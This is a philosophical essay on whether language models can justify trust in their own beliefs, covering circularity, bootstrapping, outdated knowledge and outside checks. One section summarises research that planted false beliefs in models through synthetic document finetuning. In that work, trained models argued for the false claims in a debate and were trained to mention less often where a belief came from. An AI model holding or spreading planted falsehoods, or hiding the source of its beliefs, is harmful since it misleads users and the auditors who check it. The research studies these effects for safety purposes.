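In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the *analytic/synthetic distinction*, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction separates statements that are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried") from statements whose truth also depends on how the world is. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he seemed to do so because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction sound.

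Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls a factor irrelevant if it influenced a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Training isn't always irrelevant in this sense. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, points out that the cause of a belief can also be the grounds for it. For example, he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. If a model answers "1889" because thousands of people who knew the date wrote it down, the cause of its belief has a lot to do with whether the belief is true. If it dates a chapel to 1742 only because its developers licensed one archive and not another that prints 1724, its position is more like Cohen's.

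White doubts that irrelevant influences are a problem of their own. He thinks Cohen's discovery is troubling only because it points to an actual or potential disagreement among equally capable philosophers. Vavova replies that the worry can survive without any disagreement, for example if a dictator has brainwashed everyone in the same way. Something similar could easily happen with language models. If two models gave different dates for the chapel, a user would know there was a problem, but if both developers had collected the same hoax page, the models would agree on the wrong date.

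Vavova imagines an experiment to find out when such an influence should change someone's mind. A woman watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, finds it convincing and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell her that for half the participants, the video contained hidden cues that made them read the data this way. She can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that she must therefore have been in the other half. The experimenters might also have been primed at some point, but they have no evidence of it, while she has evidence of a 50% chance that she was.

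Vavova uses this difference to choose between two principles:

- A person must revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken.
- A person must revise a belief to the extent that she lacks good independent reason to think she is *not* mistaken.

"Independent" means she has to set aside the belief in question and her arguments for it. Vavova accepts the first principle and rejects the second, which treats possible errors like probable ones and would oblige everyone to rule out being a brain in a vat. Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is the second principle applied to a model. On Vavova's view, then, a model that learns it is a product of training has no reason to doubt what it believes until it has evidence that the training went wrong on the subject at hand.

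Cohen probably did have evidence of that kind. Leaving the distinction aside, he thought the two universities were equally good, but their graduates held opposite views about it, so at least one university was leading its students to a false view. He could reasonably have kept his belief if he had known, for example, that Harvard's professors were unusually charismatic and Oxford's were dull.

Vavova then changes the story so that everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. To assess the distinction independently, he would have to set aside all his beliefs and would have nothing left to assess it with. Her principle therefore doesn't require him to revise anything. The sceptical argument puts a model in the same position, because it casts doubt on all of the model's beliefs at once.

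It is strange that a model may have to change its mind because of a doubt about one chapel but not because of a doubt about everything. Vavova accepts this, and claims only that her principle does not cover global error, not that global error is nothing to worry about. But the sceptical argument has a difficulty too. The model knows that it is a product of training because it read about language models in its training texts. If it suspended judgement about everything, it would no longer believe premise 1, and so would lose its reason for suspending judgement.

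### Checking a gauge against its own readings

A model might try to meet the sceptic's demand by showing that its memory has a good track record. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examines the same strategy for sense perception. One collects many cases in which someone formed a belief by looking, notes that nearly all these beliefs were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. But if one of those beliefs was that there was a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, someone has to look to confirm it, either out of the window or at a photograph.

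Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. Nobody is in a position to accept the premises without relying on perception, even though each premise is about a goldfinch or a tree and none mentions the reliability of perception. In an ordinary circular argument, the conclusion would itself be one of the premises.

Alston thinks that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeing a goldfinch, with no reason for doubt, is enough to justify a person in believing that one is there. Then she can be justified in accepting every premise before she has any view about whether perception is reliable, and she can infer the conclusion from those premises. Some philosophers would say that she must also be justified in believing that perception is reliable. Alston replies that the same demand would then apply to the combination of seeing the bird and having that belief. She would need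 a further belief that this combination is reliable, and so on without end. If we have to drop the demand at some point, we may as well not make it in the first place.

Many philosophers find this too easy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, whose car has a very reliable fuel gauge, though she has no evidence that it is reliable. Each time she looks at the gauge, she notes that it reads "full" and, relying on it, that the tank is full. After many such notes, she concludes that the gauge is always right. Vogel calls this *bootstrapping*. Every step comes from a reliable process, so a reliabilist seems forced to say that Roxanne now knows her gauge is reliable. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* describes Stewart Cohen's version, which uses coloured cards. Someone sees that a card looks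 red, concludes that it is red, and then concludes that it is the colour it looks. After enough cards, they conclude that their colour vision is reliable without ever having tested it.

A model would be bootstrapping if it answered 100 questions from memory and then marked its answers from memory. Bayes' theorem shows what is wrong with the result:

odds that it is reliable, after the test = odds before × P(score | reliable) / P(score | unreliable)

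If the model recalls the same things both times, it scores 100 whether its memories are true or false. The probability of that score is 1 in both cases, so the score doesn't change the odds that the memories are true.

Wittgenstein has a similar case in *Philosophical Investigations*. Someone isn't sure he has remembered a train's departure time correctly, so he pictures the timetable page. If he can't test whether the picture is correct, it can't confirm the time. Wittgenstein compares relying on it to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

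Asking a model the same question again is much like buying another copy of the same newspaper to check a story. Suppose that a model's weights favour the right date for 70% of questions of a certain kind and a wrong date for the other 30%, and that the model gives the favoured date in 95% of its answers and some other, wrong date in the rest. A single answer then has a 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 67% chance of being right. If the model gives the same date ten times, that date is almost certainly the favoured one, so the chance rises to 70%, where it would stay even after a thousand more identical answers.

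A model's answers can differ between attempts, unlike copies of a newspaper. If a model gives six different dates in ten attempts, the user learns that it is probably guessing. So repetition can expose an answer that the weights barely support, but it can't show that a stable answer is true. For example, the largest OLMo 2 model often repeated wrong answers about news that could not have been in its training data.

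Bootstrapping can be ruled out by requiring that one know a source is reliable *before* gaining knowledge from it. But it is hard to see how anyone could find out that a source is reliable without first knowing that some of what it delivers is true. Ancient sceptics called this the problem of the criterion. Checking against other sources doesn't solve it, because one would first have to know that they are reliable too. The choice seems to be between making knowledge of one's own reliability too easy and making it impossible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would rather make it too easy, and nobody has a completely satisfactory solution. Premise 2 imposes the requirement that makes it impossible, and people fail to meet that requirement just as models do.

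Circular arguments clearly fail against a doubt that someone already has. Thomas Reid remarked that it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Alston agrees that evidence from perception can't rationally convince a person who truly doubts perception, and *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016) argues that his tolerance for circular arguments has worse consequences than he thought. Someone with a reason to distrust her colour vision can't restore her trust by looking at more coloured cards. Likewise, a model with evidence that it was badly trained on some subject can't remove the doubt by recalling more about that subject.

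### Trusting oneself without proof

Perhaps people don't need to prove that their own faculties are reliable, if no one can. Richard Foley argued in a 2001 book that all inquiry involves some trust in oneself that no argument can replace. He held that a person's beliefs are rational if they stand up to her own most careful criticism. Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that people trust their faculties before they reflect on them. When they discover that they can't defend those faculties without relying on them, she thought, the reasonable response is to go on trusting them while trying conscientiously to get at the truth. Both think that self-trust commits a person to some trust in others, whose faculties are much like hers.

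Crispin Wright holds that people have an *entitlement* to take the reliability of their basic sources for granted without evidence, because anyone who refused would be unable to inquire into anything. Duncan Pritchard has objected that this shows only that trust is practically necessary. A sceptic could agree that we have to trust our senses in daily life and still deny that we have any reason to think they are accurate.

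A more serious objection is that self-trust permits any starting point. A model trained only on texts by people who think the Earth is flat would keep its beliefs however carefully it criticised them, because it would be using the same texts to criticise them. Foley accepts that beliefs can be rational in his sense and still be badly wrong.

Defenders of self-trust can answer that inquiry starts from trust, and that someone who trusts herself must also take it seriously when her beliefs conflict with each other or with experience. The flat-Earth model would face such a conflict once it predicted when a ship would disappear over the horizon and received the result. This is a good answer for people, who can't avoid seeing results. But a model that answers from its weights and never receives the outcomes may not encounter these conflicts. Self-trust may well excuse it from suspending judgement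 about everything, but doesn't help it identify which beliefs to check.

### Beliefs that have gone out of date

Evidence about particular kinds of belief is more useful. If someone asks a chatbot to name a country's prime minister with its search tool off, the name it gives may have been correct when its training texts were written. Even a perfect memory of those texts can fall short of Goldman's standard on this question, because the country may have a new prime minister.

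To allow for this, the model needs to know today's date, which its developers can put in the context, and the date at which its knowledge ends. Developers often publish a training cutoff, but *Dated Data* (2024) shows that this can be misleading. It describes a way to find a model's *effective cutoff* for a given resource by testing the model on versions of that resource from different dates. The measure is *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly:

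perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

The version with the lowest perplexity marks the effective cutoff. For many models, this cutoff differed drastically from the reported date, partly because web archives often contain text from a different time than the archive itself, and partly because of problems with removing duplicates. Someone might take tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022.

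*LLMLagBench* (2025) gives three different dates for one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Its developer declared a cutoff of July 2024, the benchmark detected one of September 2023, and the model itself reported September 2021. To see how much this matters, suppose that a user asks about the prime minister in September 2026, and that prime ministers in that country leave at random times, after four years on average. The chance that someone is still in office t years later is then

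P(still in office) = e^(−t/4)

| End of the model's knowledge | Years since then | Chance that its answer is still right |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for time passing | 0 | 100% |
| July 2024, as declared | 2.2 | 58% |
| September 2023, as detected | 3 | 47% |
| September 2021, as the model reported | 5 | 29% |

A model that relied on the declared date would rate its answer more likely right than wrong, but based on the detected date, the answer is more likely wrong. Even 47% may be too high, because if the prime minister took office shortly before the cutoff, far more of the training texts may name the predecessor.

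*LLMLagBench* suggests that the cutoff date the model gives reflects either overcautious training or poor self-assessment. The newer model may instead have learned an older model's date and given it as its own, since early versions of ChatGPT gave September 2021 as their cutoff and many web pages repeat it. If so, premise 3 is right about this case, because the model's information about its training came from that training and was wrong.

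A model that has reason to doubt some of its beliefs need not suspend judgement about the rest. The passage of time is a reason to doubt a belief about who holds an office, but not that 17 × 23 = 391 or that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. The model then has to act on its doubt. GPT-OSS-120B often failed to do this and kept trying to answer questions about events after its cutoff.

### Beliefs that someone has planted

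Developers can also deliberately give a model a false belief. Safety researchers do this to see how a model behaves when it believes something untrue about its situation, and it also directly tests whether a model can find a false belief in itself. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three methods, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B: writing a persuasive prompt, editing the weights associated with a particular fact, and *synthetic document finetuning*. For the last, they trained the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and papers consistent with the false claim, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

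The 24 planted claims were all false but varied in plausibility. Some were about events after the model's cutoff, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, and others were about earlier events, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. The claims included subtle technical falsehoods (Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and egregious ones (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

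The researchers wanted to know whether the models believed these claims or only repeated them. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Without mentioning the claim, they asked the models to write code for a smart oven or to estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models trained on the documents generally used the false temperature in these tasks, and so did models that had only read it in a prompt. Editing the weights was a poor way to implant the claims.

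The researchers told the model that it had been "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles. Models given the false claim in a prompt often abandoned it, but models trained on the documents were only slightly less likely to give the false answer than before. Most of the beliefs trained in through documents also survived a four-turn debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions, and some of the models tried to persuade Claude that the claims were true.

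The warning was true, came from outside the model, and was about the very question it had to answer. On Vavova's principle, the model should have become less confident. It is harder to say how often it failed to, because the researchers' scoring left out ambiguous responses, including replies like "I'm no longer sure" that might have been exactly what the principle required. Among the clear answers, the warning rarely turned a false one into a true one.

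Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning would weaken false beliefs. They planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. They told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge contradicted anything else. None of the ways they extended its reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one case the reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but the final answer was still 450°F. The model was checking its memory against the same memory, like the man in Wittgenstein's timetable example.

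The egregious claims were much more fragile. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but it could pick out the error when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong. Presumably it could do this because it still knew a lot of physics that didn't fit the law. This counts against premise 3 to some extent. A model can use some beliefs from its training to check others, as long as they didn't all go wrong together. This check helps little with an isolated and plausible claim, such as the date of a chapel, because nothing else the model knows depends on it.

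The researchers also looked for planted beliefs inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, added 20 facts the model already knew, and trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these subjects at a time, testing each probe on the one left out. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Some of the successes may have reflected wording rather than truth, since the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does. If a probe with labelled examples and access to the activations can't distinguish a plausible planted belief from a genuine one, the model is unlikely to do so by introspection. A more complicated probe might do better, though.

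The date was one useful clue, because a belief about something that happened after a model's training supposedly ended is suspicious whatever its content. When asked about an event after the cutoff, the unaltered model declined to answer about half the time on the grounds that the event was too recent. The model trained on the false documents still did so 20% of the time.

More recently, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an easier way to plant beliefs. The researchers used documents about thousands of different facts to train a single model to believe whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. Each doubling of the number of facts in training deepened the model's belief in new facts by about the same amount. Further training made the model mention less often that it was following the prompt, and the method then nearly matched ordinary document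 training on some tests. The source of such a belief is in the model's context, but the model has been trained to mention it less often. The model was small, and a first attempt to use the method in safety audits gave negative results, partly because small models often act as if they believe an ordinary prompt.

Philosophers would disagree about whether a planted belief is justified, much as they do about the Sally who has forgotten the tabloid. Goldman would say that it isn't, and Feldman and Conee would say that it can be. After the warning, though, Feldman and Conee would have to say that the model is less justified than before.

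### What outside checks can do

Premise 3 fails for evidence that a model gets from outside its training, such as a web page, a calculator's output or a correction from a user. But like the person with the photograph, the model still has to read this evidence, using an ability it learned in training.

How much this matters depends on which ability is in doubt. A model with a search tool can check its memory for a date by reading, just as Roxanne could check her gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. The check is useful because recalling a date and reading one can fail separately. A training text that left a model with the wrong year for a chapel wouldn't normally cause it to misread "1742" on the parish website. But the model has no similar way to check its reading and reasoning as a whole, because it would have to read the results and reason about them. Alston calls a source *basic* if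 every otherwise good argument for its reliability draws on the source itself. Memory for dates isn't basic for a model with a search tool, but reading and reasoning probably are.

The boundary between an outside check and bootstrapping is a matter of degree. Suppose a model is equally likely to be a reliable one, which remembers 95% of dates correctly, or an unreliable one, which remembers 60%. It looks up ten dates on accurate web pages and reports that all ten match its memory. How much that report is worth depends on how often the model overlooks a page that contradicts it:

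| Contradictions overlooked | Ten matches if reliable | Ten matches if unreliable | Odds that it is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 0.6% | 99 to 1 |
| Half | 77.6% | 10.7% | 7 to 1 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

In the last row, the model has web pages in its context but is no better off than Roxanne. Real models can err in this direction. The small models in *Cited but Unused* cited passages that contradicted what they had just written, and Qwen3-32B explained away the usual advice about cakes.

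If a model remembers from its training that published evaluations found models like it to be right 90% of the time, it is still relying on its memory to show that its memory is reliable. If its developers put the figure in its context, the evidence is new, but the model has to be right about which model it is and whether the question resembles those in the test. On the factual benchmark from Artificial Analysis, the share of full answers that were right was about 17 points higher for Gemini 4 Carbon than for Claude Fable 5.1, so either model would misjudge its own accuracy by that much if it mistook itself for the other.

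Feedback during training changes a model's weights whether or not the model has any reason to trust it. This can make the model more reliable, which is all a reliabilist requires, without giving it any grounds for thinking that it is. It can also make the model worse, if the people who rate its answers reward whatever sounds right. In a conversation, feedback is one more text for the model to interpret. When Ranjan and colleagues told models after each reply whether it was correct, the models got no better overall at distinguishing their own words from supplied ones.

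People can check a model's answers without relying on the model, so they avoid the circularity it faces in checking itself. A historian can compare what the model wrote about a chapel with the building accounts in the archive. She relies on her own eyes and judgement, which she can't prove reliable either, but she relied on those before there were language models. The model is less well placed to benefit from her work, because it receives her verdict as text that it has to believe and act on. Her colleagues don't have to depend on the model doing so, since they can use ordinary software to compare each date with the archive's records and hold back any that don't match.
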